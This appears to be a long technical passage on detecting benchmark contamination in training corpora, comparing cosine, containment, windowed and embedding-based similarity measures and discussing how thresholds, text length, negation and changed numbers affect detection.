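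The same threshold is too strict for long items. A 50-word item that shares 25 words with a 50-word passage scores only 0.50. In the model, an overlap that large has less than a 1 in 100 trillion probability of occurring by chance, so it is better evidence of a connection than the five-word match at 0.80. A check that uses one threshold for all lengths would flag the five-word match but miss the 50-word one.

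The error rates for a benchmark therefore depend on its mix of item lengths. Someone who tunes a threshold on long word problems and then applies it to one-line trivia questions should expect a higher false-alarm rate than they measured during tuning.

### Cutting the passages into windows

The most direct remedy for burial is to cut each document into overlapping windows of about the item's length and compare the item with each window. At a threshold of 0.80, a 20-word item can be found in a window of up to 31 words. A window that is entirely inside a longer item scores the square root of the ratio of the window's length to the item's, so 31-word windows also work for items of up to 48 words.

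The windows must overlap, or the boundary between two of them could cut an item in half. With 31-word windows that start every 11 words, any exact copy of 20 to 48 words will score 0.80 or more in at least one window, wherever the copy begins, as long as no word repeats. A benchmark with a wider range of item lengths needs several window sizes.

This multiplies the work, because a 500-word passage becomes about 44 windows. A trillion-word corpus becomes about 90 billion windows instead of two billion passages.

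Surrounding text also reduces the number of changed words the check can tolerate. A 20-word item that sits whole in a 31-word window scores 0.803. If one of its words differs, the score falls to 0.763 and the check misses it. To still allow four replaced words, the researcher needs a window of exactly 20 words that lines up with the item, which means starting a new window at every word. That takes 11 times as many windows again. Windows also fail when a page separates the parts of an item, for example by printing the questions at the top and the answers at the bottom.

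### Measuring containment

Another approach is to change the score so that only the item's length counts. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997), defined two measures for comparing web pages. Let S(A) be the set of all runs of w consecutive words in text A. For w = 1, it is just the set of A's words. Then

resemblance(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

containment of A in B = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|

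Resemblance is the share of runs in either text that occur in both. The containment of text A in text B is the share of A's runs that also occur in B. If B includes all of A as a continuous stretch, this containment is 1, however long B is.

When no word repeats and w = 1, the cosine is the geometric mean of the item's containment in the passage and the passage's containment in the item. For the 20-word item in a 500-word passage, these are 1 and 20/500 = 0.04, so the cosine is √(1 × 0.04) = 0.20. It is low only because the passage has 480 words that are not in the item, and those words have no bearing on whether the passage leaks the item. Resemblance is even worse for this purpose, at 0.04.

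Containment has the opposite weakness. A long enough page contains most common words, so it will contain most of the words of a short item by chance. Matching longer runs of words makes this less likely. Broder compares "a rose is a rose is a rose" with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". The second text does not quote the first, yet the containment of the first in the second is 1 for single words, pairs and triples, and drops to 1/3 only for runs of four words. Longer runs also make containment more sensitive to rewording, as with n-gram overlap.

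Broder also showed how to estimate both measures from small samples of each document's runs, and used resemblance to group more than 30 million web pages. Broder acknowledges that the estimates are "rather error prone" for a short text inside a much longer one. For a page of about 10,000 words, the method keeps one run in 64. The MATH question has only seven three-word runs, so the sample would include none of them about 90% of the time. A contamination check needs the exact overlap or a much larger sample.

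Shivakumar and Garcia-Molina had proposed a similar measure two years earlier. Their system, SCAM, compared documents registered by publishers with newsgroup posts and other online text. *The SCAM Approach to Copy Detection in Digital Libraries* reports that it helped to find several plagiarised technical papers in early 1995. A person still had to examine each match. SCAM divided the dot product by the squared length of one text's vector instead of the product of both lengths. It did this for each text in turn and kept the higher result, up to a maximum of 1. With this measure, the three words among eight score 1 instead of 0.61.

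SCAM counts a shared word only if it occurs about equally often in both texts. Barrón-Cedeño, Eiselt and Rosso (2009), in *Monolingual Text Similarity Measures*, give the condition as

f/g + g/f < 2.5

where f and g are the word's counts in the two texts. In effect, neither count may be twice the other or more. The rule prevents a page that merely repeats one word of the document from scoring highly, but it throws away scale invariance. A text pasted twice has counts exactly twice the original's, so no word qualifies and the score is 0. The rule would also be a poor fit for benchmark items. On a page of exercises about integers, "integers" may occur thirty times, and it would not count towards a match with an item that uses it once.

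### Dividing by less, or not at all

Singhal and colleagues kept the cosine but weakened the division. They replaced the document's vector length with

(1 − slope) × pivot + slope × length

The pivot is a fixed value, usually the average vector length in the collection, and the slope is a number below 1 that the researcher tunes. A document whose vector length equals the pivot keeps its old divisor. Documents with longer vectors get a smaller divisor than before, which raises their scores, and those with shorter vectors get a larger one.

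Average precision measures how well a system ranks relevant documents above others. On the 50 queries, the best slope (0.75) raised it from 0.284 to 0.317, a gain of 11.7%. The same slope did about as well on 150 other queries. Replacing the vector length with the number of different words in the document increased the gain to 18.3% and stopped the system from favouring very long documents.

These are large gains for a search engine, but pivoting would do little to help find a short item inside a long passage. With a pivot of 10 and a slope of 0.7, the 20-word item in a 500-word passage scores 0.24 instead of 0.20. The scores also no longer have a fixed scale, since an exact copy of the 20-word item would score 0.73 and one of a 400-word item would score 1.18. That doesn't matter for ranking documents against one query, but it makes a single threshold harder to interpret.

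Some dataset builders do not divide by length. Khot, Clark and colleagues (2020) wanted to keep similar questions out of different parts of *QASC*, a set of 9,980 science questions. Each question starts from one of 928 short "seed facts", such as "pesticides cause pollution". The researchers scored each pair of facts by tf-idf overlap, "not normalized by length", and looked for the split with the lowest total similarity between facts in different parts. To finish the computation within an hour, they ignored pairs that scored below 10.

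A cut-off of 10 on this scale differs from a cosine threshold because a score not divided by length has no upper limit and grows with each shared word, so it roughly measures how much evidence there is. This suits QASC because seed facts are single sentences, and no fact can score high just by being long. A training corpus contains pages of all lengths, and long pages would score high through accidental matches, as they did in early search engines.

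Not dividing by length doesn't help with paraphrases either. With the invented word frequencies used earlier for tf-idf, the MATH question has a dot product of 14 with the question about factors of 11 but only 5 with the paraphrase, so a cut-off of 10 would flag the factors question and miss the paraphrase.

The next table compares these scores for an item of 20 different words. In the last row, a 500-word page shares 12 words with the item by chance, and these are spread evenly across the page. Apart from the copy pasted twice, no text repeats a word.

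| Training text | Cosine | Best 31-word window | Containment, single words | SCAM | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Copy pasted twice | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 40 |
| Copy inside a 500-word page | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Rewording that keeps 12 words | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 12 |
| Unrelated 500-word page | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 12 |

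Containment, SCAM and the dot product all find the buried copy, but they give the rewording and the unrelated page the same score. Windows also find the copy, and they distinguish the rewording from the unrelated page because they require the shared words to be close together. They are the best of these options if the extra comparisons are feasible. A compromise that needs fewer comparisons is to pick out candidate pages with containment and cut only those into windows.

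### Thresholds by length and shared rare words

Even with windows, a score of 0.80 is weak evidence for a five-word item and strong evidence for a 50-word one. One solution is to sort the items into length bands and give each band its own threshold, for example an exact match for five-word items, 0.80 for ten-word items and 0.50 for 50-word items. But each band then needs its own set of checked pairs to tune the threshold on. Splitting MBPP's 257 tasks into four equal bands would leave about 64 in each, and few of those may have known duplicates.

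Another answer is to require a minimum number of shared rare words as well as a minimum score. String-matching tools already use rarity in a similar way. Like GPT-3's filter, the tool described in NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination* by default ignores n-grams that appear more than ten times.

Tf-idf weights can be used to set the minimum. With base-10 logarithms, a word that occurs in one passage in 1,000 has a rarity factor of 3. If words occurred independently, the probability that a random passage contains all the shared words would be 10^-s, where s is the sum of their rarity factors. Two words with factors of 3 would then occur together in one passage in a million. In a corpus of a billion passages, s would have to exceed 9 for the expected number of accidental matches to fall below one. Related words tend to occur together, so a safe minimum would be higher.

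With the invented frequencies, the factors of the MATH question's words add up to 12, so a passage is unlikely to contain all of those words by accident. A short question made of common words might not reach 9 even if every word matched, in which case a check based on single words could not distinguish a copy from a coincidence. Word order might still help, since a particular sequence of common words can be rare.

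The paraphrase and the test item share words whose factors add up to only 3, so about a million of the billion passages would share as much with the item as the paraphrase does.

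## Comparing embeddings instead of words

In a word-count vector, each word has its own position, so "multiples" is as unrelated to "divisible" as it is to any other word. The positions in an embedding don't correspond to individual words, and the embedding model is trained to give related texts similar vectors. A paraphrase of a benchmark item can therefore score high even if it shares few words with the original. A different question on the same subject can also score high.

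### How a network learns to make embeddings

Most embedding models start from a language model such as BERT. The model splits the text into tokens and computes a vector for each token that also depends on the surrounding words, so "positive" gets different vectors in "positive integers" and "positive attitude". It then combines the token vectors into a single vector, a step called pooling. *DefSent* (2021) describes three pooling methods: using the vector of a special token at the start of the text, averaging all the token vectors, or taking the largest value in each dimension across the token vectors.

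Pooling alone gives poor results. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which introduced a widely copied training method, compared cosine similarities with people's ratings of how similar two sentences were. Averaged BERT vectors reached a rank correlation of 54.8, where 100 is perfect agreement. Averaged vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, did better at 61.3. After extra training on sentence pairs, the basic Sentence-BERT model reached 74.9.

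That training used about a million sentence pairs, each labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The same network turns the two sentences into vectors u and v. A small classifier then predicts the label from u, v and the absolute differences between them, and training adjusts the network to reduce the classifier's errors.

Many later models use contrastive training, which works on the cosine directly. The developers collect pairs of related texts, such as questions and their answers, and process them in batches. For a text q with partner p, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

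loss = −log [exp(cos(q, p) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(q, pⱼ) / τ)]

The sum covers the partners of all the texts in the batch, including p, and τ is a small constant such as 0.05. Suppose there are only two candidates. If the true partner scores 0.80 and the other text 0.70, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If both score 0.75, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training reduces the loss by turning q towards its partner and away from the other texts. Over millions of pairs, "divisible by" and "multiples of" occur with similar partners, so texts that contain either phrase get similar vectors.

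### What counts as related

The meaning of a high score depends on the training pairs. Question-and-answer pairs train the network to place a question near text that answers it, while titles paired with abstracts train it to recognise topics. A contamination check has the narrower task of determining whether two texts pose the same problem, and contrastive training may teach the network little about that. If the other texts in a batch are about different subjects, the network can match pairs by topic and never has to distinguish multiples of 11 from multiples of 7. Some developers make the task harder by adding wrong partners that are deliberately similar to the right one.

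The tests used to rank embedding models have the same bias. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) points to a task in the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a standard test suite, in which models sort scientific papers into fields such as physics and computer science. A model can do well on this task while ignoring nearly every number in the papers.

Related but different problems can score very high. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026), which presents a method that retrieves worked reasoning for a model to use, removed texts that scored above 0.90 against its test questions. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of the 500 questions in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, still scored 0.864 on average and 0.898 at most. The paper concluded that no near-duplicates remained, but its audit used the same score and cut-off as the filter, so it could not have found any that the filter had missed. The audit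 does show that many neighbours sit just below the threshold. The paper describes some of them as structural analogues, which are different problems with a similar structure.

Spiesberger and colleagues had the same difficulty with ZebraLogic. Apart from the copies and a few semantic duplicates, most of the high-scoring matches were much easier puzzles of the same type. For MuSR, a benchmark of story-based reasoning problems, the highest score was only about 0.4, and they found no duplicates when they read the top matches.

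Their results for the programming benchmarks are more encouraging. Among pairs drawn from the top 0.1% of scores, the share of real duplicates rose from almost zero at the lowest scores to between 60% and 85% at scores above 0.8. The score was informative, but a substantial minority of the highest matches were false alarms. Their embedding model, llama-embed-nemotron-8B, ranked second on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark when they ran the search, so a weaker model might do worse.

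### A detection test from 2023

Yang and colleagues ran an early direct test of whether embeddings detect reworded benchmark items. For each of three MMLU subjects, they used 100 pairs that each matched an item with its rewording, plus 100 random pairs. They repeated the test with verbatim copies and with Chinese translations in place of the rewordings.

They used two small embedding models, both with a threshold of 0.5. One was trained mainly on English questions and answers, and the other on several languages. The results are F1 scores:

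F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

The numbers in brackets are the duplicates found out of 100, calculated from the F1 scores. A verbatim copy has a cosine of 1 with the original, so the embedding checks must have found all 100 verbatim copies, and only false alarms can have lowered their F1. If all three versions were tested with the same random pairs, they had the same false alarms, so each score matches only one number of duplicates found.

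| Items | 10-gram overlap | English-centred embeddings | Multilingual embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, verbatim | 0.926 | 0.990 (100) | 0.939 (100) |
| Algebra, reworded | 0 (0) | 0.985 (99) | 0.934 (99) |
| Algebra, Chinese | 0 (0) | 0.179 (10) | 0.939 (100) |
| Sociology, verbatim | 1 (100) | 0.995 (100) | 1 (100) |
| Sociology, reworded | 0 (0) | 0.985 (98) | 0.985 (97) |
| Sociology, Chinese | 0 (0) | 0.020 (1) | 1 (100) |
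| US history, verbatim | 0.816 | 0.980 (100) | 0.990 (100) |
| US history, reworded | 0 (0) | 0.805 (70) | 0.111 (6) |
| US history, Chinese | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.985 (99) |

The multilingual model must have missed most of the reworded history questions to score an F1 of 0.111. A check that flagged all 200 pairs would find every duplicate and raise 100 false alarms, for an F1 of 200/300 = 0.667. Six duplicates found and two false alarms give 12/(12 + 94 + 2) = 0.111, and the same two false alarms explain the 0.990 on verbatim copies. Even if the random pairs differed between the two tests, the model can't have found more than 11 of the 100 reworded duplicates.

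Strangely, this model recognised 99 history questions in Chinese but only six in reworded English. With a single set of 100 questions, it is hard to know whether the model, the threshold or the rewording caused this. The English-centred model's failure on Chinese is easier to explain, since little in its training would have taught it to match Chinese sentences with English ones that mean the same thing.

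F1 also makes it hard to see how many false alarms the 10-gram rule raises. The score is 0 whenever a method finds no duplicates, however many false alarms it raises. If the rule found all the verbatim history questions, its F1 of 0.816 means it also flagged 45 of the 100 random pairs.

For HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, Yang and colleagues compared the originals with rewritten Python and with translations into C and JavaScript. They used thresholds of 0.6 for the English-centred model and 0.9 for CodeLlama, a code-writing model.

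| Items | 10-gram overlap | CodeLlama, 0.9 | English-centred embeddings, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 1 (100) | 0.966 (100) | 0.985 (100) |
| Rewritten Python | 0 (0) | 0.903 (88) | 0.938 (91) |
| C | 0 (0) | 0.438 (30) | 0.774 (65) |
| JavaScript | 0 (0) | 0.503 (36) | 0.788 (67) |

Yang and colleagues suggest that C was harder than JavaScript because JavaScript is more like Python, although the difference is small for the English-centred model.

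False alarms would be more common in practice than in this test, which uses random pairs of questions. Two random history questions might be about different centuries, but a search of a corpus keeps the highest of millions of scores, so it finds the texts most likely to be confused with the item. Even with random pairs, the multilingual model flagged 13 of 100 in algebra. Typical similarity also varies between subjects, so one threshold may not suit them all. Yang and colleagues recommend having a language model judge the closest matches.

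A check that finds about 90% of deliberately rewritten programs can miss nearly all the looser duplicates in real training data. Spiesberger and colleagues tried UniXcoder, an embedding model for code, on the MBPP duplicates they had confirmed in Olmo 3's data, and a threshold of 0.8 would have removed 0.20% of the pairs. That threshold may have been too strict for UniXcoder, and their definition of a duplicate is much looser than a rewrite of the same program. They had also found the pairs with a different embedding model, which favours that other model in any comparison.

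### Why some developers still match strings

Ai2's researchers tried matching whole strings, n-grams and embeddings when they built Tülu 3, a set of open models released in 2024. They found n-grams the most useful. Embeddings could in principle catch paraphrases, but the researchers struggled to tell them from prompts that only posed the same sort of problem on the same sort of topic.

They marked a token in a test item as matched if it belonged to a run of eight tokens that also appeared in a training prompt. They then flagged the item if more than half of its tokens matched the same prompt. The rule also caught some maths problems in which only the numbers differed. The MATH question about multiples of 11 shares its first eight words with the same question about 7. If each word counts as one token, eight of its nine tokens match, so the rule flags it. The paraphrase with "divisible by 11"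 shares no run of eight, so the rule misses it.

The word-overlap rule misses problems that share a looser template. In the GSM-8K problems about Emil and Diane, the longest shared sequence of words is "what is the sum of the ages of", which covers eight of the 40 words in the test item. Embeddings might match them because both stories have the same structure and topic.

Ai2's judgement is most relevant to the kind of data it was filtering. Many training prompts for maths and coding resemble test items without duplicating them, so a similarity search returns a long list of plausible matches.

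Ai2 used n-grams again for a later model, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). Ai2's Decon tool divides each test item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a source passage. A strong match on a long, informative question is enough to count as contamination. If the question is short or edited, the tool also looks for a matching answer. A matching source passage counts for little by itself. A single embedding of the whole item loses these distinctions because it combines the question, answer and passage into one vector.

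### Changed numbers

Deng and colleagues tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", Alice has a 20% stake in the right answer and a 5% stake in the wrong one. A model passes if the right answer has the higher cosine with the question. Average accuracy across all the number formats tested was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

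Embedding models built from large language models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for smaller BERT-style models. The best result for any model and format was 74.2%, by NV-Embed-v2 on numbers such as 0.5 and 0.8. The average on four-digit whole numbers was exactly 50%.

This task requires more than a contamination check does. A model could give 20% and 5% clearly different vectors and still fail, because it also has to place 20% nearer to "over 15%". The low scores therefore don't prove that embeddings ignore numbers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested the vectors more directly by checking whether their similarity depended more on how numbers are written or on their values. In 19 of 24 models, it followed the written form more closely. Such a model would tend to place 199 nearer to 1999, which adds one digit, than to 200, which changes all three.

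A check built on these embeddings will often give a high score to a problem whose numbers have changed. Anyone who doesn't count such problems as contamination will have to remove them by reading the matches or comparing the numbers separately.

### Negation

An embedding check may treat two questions as near-duplicates even when a "not" in one of them changes the answer, as in "Which of these animals is a mammal?" and "Which of these animals is not a mammal?"

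In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to "may be available" in a long sentence about grants produced a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the two sentences produced 0.98, so the reversal scored higher than the harmless change. Most of the models compared in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) also failed a simple example that compared a paraphrase with a negation. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026), negated sentences were clearly further from the originals than lightly altered ones were in one combination of model and data, but not in others.

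*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) helps to explain the mixed results. Frias studied software that uses cosine thresholds to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. One such check, already in use, missed all 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning. It gave a score of 0.9608 when "withhold the study drug" had become "administer the study drug". All 56 altered instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so no threshold could separate the two groups well.

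This check detected changed quantities even less often than negations. In the two sets of examples, an instruction with a changed quantity or unit scored lower than a faithful rewrite in only 16% and 7% of comparisons.

Frias then separated the effect of wording from the effect of meaning. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing most of the words. When Frias compared reversals that kept most of the wording with restatements that changed most of it, every reversal scored higher than every restatement in 13 of 18 tests. When both kept about the same share of the original words, some models did much better. With the two strongest models, a restatement scored higher than a reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons.

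These models captured some of the difference in meaning, but differences in wording could outweigh it. Frias used only ten pairs of each kind for each task, so the percentages are rough. Wording also outweighed meaning with word counts, where the MATH question about 7 outscored the true paraphrase. Embeddings can narrow that gap, but a threshold low enough to catch heavy rewording will still match many questions in which a small edit changes the answer.

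### Long passages

Copying an item into a long passage also lowers its embedding score, and how much depends on what the rest of the passage is about. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models* that the embeddings of longer texts tend to cluster together. They attribute this to attention, which passes information between the tokens' vectors and smooths away more of their differences as a text grows. A threshold chosen on short texts may therefore not suit long passages.

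Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that length is not the underlying cause. They blame pooling, which does the most damage when a text combines sentences with different meanings. In their simplified model, a passage's vector is the average of k sentence vectors, each of length 1. The average cosine between the passage and its own sentences is then

√(1 − C × (k − 1) / k)

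where C is the average of 1 minus the cosine over all pairs of sentences. If the sentences have nothing in common, C is 1 and the result is √(1/k). This matches the earlier word-count formula for an item that makes up one part in k of a page. If all the sentences mean the same thing, C is 0 and the passage scores 1 with each of them, however long it is.

Real networks process the whole passage at once instead of averaging sentence vectors. Gao and colleagues tested whether the formula's prediction still held by joining groups of ten sentences from scientific papers and embedding each group as one passage. The more varied the sentences were, the further the passage's embedding was from theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

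They also found that the average cosine between ordinary sentences from the same collection differed greatly between models. It was about 0.2 for all-mpnet, 0.4 for bge-large and 0.8 for e5-large. The next table uses these averages in the simplified model to compare a ten-sentence passage that includes a one-sentence item with one that doesn't, assuming that every pair of different sentences has the average similarity.

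| Model | Two different sentences | Passage with the item | Passage without the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| bge-large | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| e5-large | 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the first two models would miss the passage that contains the item, while e5-large would flag both passages. Gao and colleagues note that the three models perform about equally well in practice. However, e5-large's scores fall in a narrower range, so a difference of 0.02 may mean more than it would with another model. The main risk is using a threshold that was chosen for a different model. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) likewise finds that the reliability of cosine depends on how a model's vectors are spread out, and offers a way to check this.

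Cutting documents into shorter windows reduces the dilution for embeddings as it does for word counts. It also helps keep text from being lost to input limits. Many models accept only a limited amount of text, 512 tokens in the case of BERT, and software often drops the rest without warning, so an item beyond that point has no effect on the vector.

### Whether the cosine is arbitrary

A more basic objection is that the cosine between learned vectors may not measure anything. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proved that this can happen in some recommender systems, which predict what a user will like.

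The systems they studied learn a vector for each user and each item, such as a film, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Suppose a user has the vector (2, 1) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predicted interest is 3 for the first film and 1 for the second, and the cosine between the two films' vectors is 0.

Multiplying the first number in each film's vector by 3 and dividing the user's first number by 3 changes the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8. Making the same change to the second number instead gives a cosine of −0.8. The training data can't be used to tell which cosine is right, because all three versions give the same predictions.

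In matrix form, the predictions depend on the product ABᵀ, where A produces the user vectors and B holds the item vectors. For any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal,

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

D stretches or shrinks each position of the vectors separately. The predictions stay the same because the two changes cancel, but they don't cancel in the cosine between two items, which uses only B.

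Developers add a penalty for large values during training to prevent overfitting, and the form of the penalty determines whether this freedom remains. If the penalty applies to the product ABᵀ, every choice of D has the same penalty and the cosines are arbitrary. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues could choose D so that the cosine between any two different items was 0. If the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, D changes the penalty and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are a good measure of meaning.

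They proved this only for linear models. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where several penalties and layers affect the scaling, but did not test any. Some separate evidence of distortion in a deep model comes from *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, in which Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that cosines between BERT's word vectors understate how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgements.

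*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the proof but attributes the problem to the training rather than the cosine. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, one position generally can't be stretched, because that would change the vectors' lengths. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the stretching has already changed their directions. The films (3, 1) and (3, −1) still have a cosine of 0.8 after scaling.

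The proof needs a slightly stronger assumption than Bouhsine states. When the original two film vectors are scaled to length 1, stretching one axis and shrinking the other can raise their cosine from 0 to 0.5 without changing either length. A third film at (1, 0) rules this out because its length would change. A large, varied set of texts will almost always include vectors that rule out any such change, so the argument should hold in practice.

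The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Steck and colleagues had already proposed training on the cosine as a remedy. Contrastive training with the loss given earlier does this. Most sentence-embedding models also use the same network for both texts, so there is no second set of vectors in which an opposite change could offset a change in the first.

Bouhsine goes further and says that sentence-transformers, a family of models that grew out of Sentence-BERT, normalise their vectors during training, but the original training method did not. Its classifier takes in the sentence vectors u and v and their differences without dividing by length, so it could compensate for a stretched position in the vectors by giving it less weight. The cosines still matched human ratings fairly well, but the loss did not guarantee this. Anyone choosing a model for a contamination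 check should therefore find out whether it was trained on cosines, instead of assuming so because its documentation recommends them.

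## Choosing the threshold

Once every item and passage has a vector, the researcher has to choose the minimum score for a pair to count as a match. Published thresholds range from 0.5 to 0.91, and few come with evidence that the value suits the data.

Developers rarely publish a cosine threshold for pretraining text. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the decontamination methods in nine reports on well-known models. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentioned matching by meaning, and it gave no details. Most published values come from smaller checks. Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022), in *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, compared search queries, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLFLOW*, compared descriptions of tools that a model can call. *Optimsyn* (2026) checked the examples that guide its method for generating training data. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*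 (2026) checked claims for a fact-checking benchmark, and Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, checked quiz questions about chess. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) checked prompts from the later stages of a language model's training.

| Source | Vectors | Texts compared | Threshold | Reason or purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
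| Fröbe and colleagues, 2022 | Sentence-BERT | Search queries and test topics | 0.91 | Lowest value with 90% precision on labelled pairs |
| Open-Platypus, 2023 | Sentence embeddings | Training items and test questions | 0.80 | None in the summary by Ravaut and colleagues |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | Two small embedding models | MMLU questions | 0.5 | None |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | CodeLlama; small English-centred model | HumanEval programs | 0.9; 0.6 | Adjusted for each model |
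| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | Tool descriptions | 0.9 | None |
| *Optimsyn*, 2026 | NV-Embed-v2 | Validation examples and test items | 0.85 | None |
| *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, 2026 | Gemma and Qwen3 embeddings | Fact-checking claims | 0.6 | Near the highest accuracy on labelled claims |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026 | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Short windows of prompts and questions | 0.75 | Decides which pairs a judge reads |
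| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | tf-idf | Quiz questions, training questions and subtitles | 0.80 | Marks near-duplicates |
| Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026 | llama-embed-nemotron-8B | Programming tasks and training text | 0.5 to 0.6 (suggested) | Where the share of duplicates rises fastest |

The threshold for the small Qwen3 embedding model is 0.6 for fact-checking claims and 0.75 in the Nemotron check. The higher value is odd because it only decides which pairs go to a judge, and a first screen should normally be lenient. A pair can also reach the judge if it shares at least half of the question's n-grams. The cosine therefore matters most for rewordings with less overlap than that, and the check misses any of these that score below 0.75.

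String matching involves a similar choice of n-gram length. The lengths in Spiesberger and colleagues' survey range from 10 to 20, with no consensus. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, raised the length for questions from a default of 5 tokens to 8. It acknowledges that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated items.

### Equal scores from different models

A score of 0.80 has no fixed meaning because the contrastive training loss depends only on the differences between cosines. In the loss given earlier, adding the same constant b to every cosine multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(b/τ), which cancels. A model that gives the true partner 0.80 and another text 0.70 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.95 and 0.85. At a threshold of 0.80, the first model flags only the true partner, while the second flags both texts.

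The constant τ affects how widely the scores spread. When τ is 0.05, a true partner that scores 0.10 higher than another text gets e² ≈ 7.4 times that text's weight in the fraction. When τ is 0.01, a difference of 0.02 has the same effect, so a model can do well with all its scores in a narrow band.

A higher threshold with one model can wrongly flag more pairs of unrelated programs than a lower threshold with another. In Yang and colleagues' HumanEval test, the F1 scores imply that CodeLlama at 0.9 wrongly flagged seven of 100 random pairs, while the small English-centred model at 0.6 flagged only three.

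The same thing happens with two kinds of vector built from the same words. Zhao and colleagues compared 110 test questions with 174 training questions and 2,564 chunks of video subtitles, using both tf-idf vectors and a version compressed by latent semantic analysis (LSA), which gives similar vectors to texts whose words tend to occur together. The table shows how each test question's highest score compares with 0.80.

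| Compared with | Vectors | Mean best score | Standard deviation | Distance from mean to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | tf-idf | 0.210 | 0.065 | 9.1 standard deviations |
| Training questions | LSA | 0.419 | 0.115 | 3.3 standard deviations |
| Subtitle chunks | tf-idf | 0.100 | 0.024 | 29 standard deviations |
| Subtitle chunks | LSA | 0.426 | 0.079 | 4.7 standard deviations |

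No question reached 0.80 on any of these measures, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that this rules out trivial lexical leakage. That conclusion is too strong for the subtitles, because the check could have missed a verbatim copy. Each chunk has 220 tokens, so a 20-word question copied into one would score only about 0.3 if all words had equal weight.

Comparing a threshold with string matching can also show how strict it is in practice. At a threshold of 0.9, Wang and colleagues flagged 2.92% of tools for one benchmark, about twelve times the 0.24% flagged by their n-gram rule. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, *Optimsyn* reports a contamination score of 0.003 at a threshold of 0.85, half the 0.006 from its 5-gram rule. The lower threshold was stricter relative to string matching, although the two studies used different n-gram rules.

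One remedy is to calibrate the threshold separately for each model. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) does this without labelled pairs. For each model, it tries 200 thresholds between the lowest and highest observed scores. It counts the function pairs that reach each threshold and pass four other tests, then chooses the highest threshold that gives the maximum count. The spread between models was 1.73-fold, which the paper presents as proof that one global threshold is unsuitable.

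The method needs tests that are independent of the cosine, and benchmark questions have no equivalent of hardware compatibility. It may also be fragile, because a single odd pair could determine the threshold. If the count includes every pair that passes both conditions, raising the threshold can only remove pairs, so the chosen value is just below the lowest-scoring pair that passed the other tests.

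Different models sometimes have the same best threshold. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, accuracy on the labelled claims peaked between 0.60 and 0.62 for both embedding models, but at 0.6 one model's accuracy was 82.2% and the other's only 75.6%.

### Differences between subjects

A single threshold can also fail within one benchmark. Yang and colleagues plotted the similarities between different questions in the same MMLU subject and found large differences between subjects. A threshold of 0.8 may work for abstract algebra, but it makes reworded sociology questions hard to detect. Lowering it to 0.4 produces many false alarms in algebra.

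Question format may explain part of this. Many algebra items end in the same "True" and "False" options, so even unrelated items have much in common. Sociology questions vary more in topic and wording.

A threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 may not work for every subject. In one detection test, 0.5 was too low for the multilingual model in algebra and too high in US history. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a single contamination figure for the whole benchmark can combine subjects where the check flags almost anything with subjects where it misses most rewordings.

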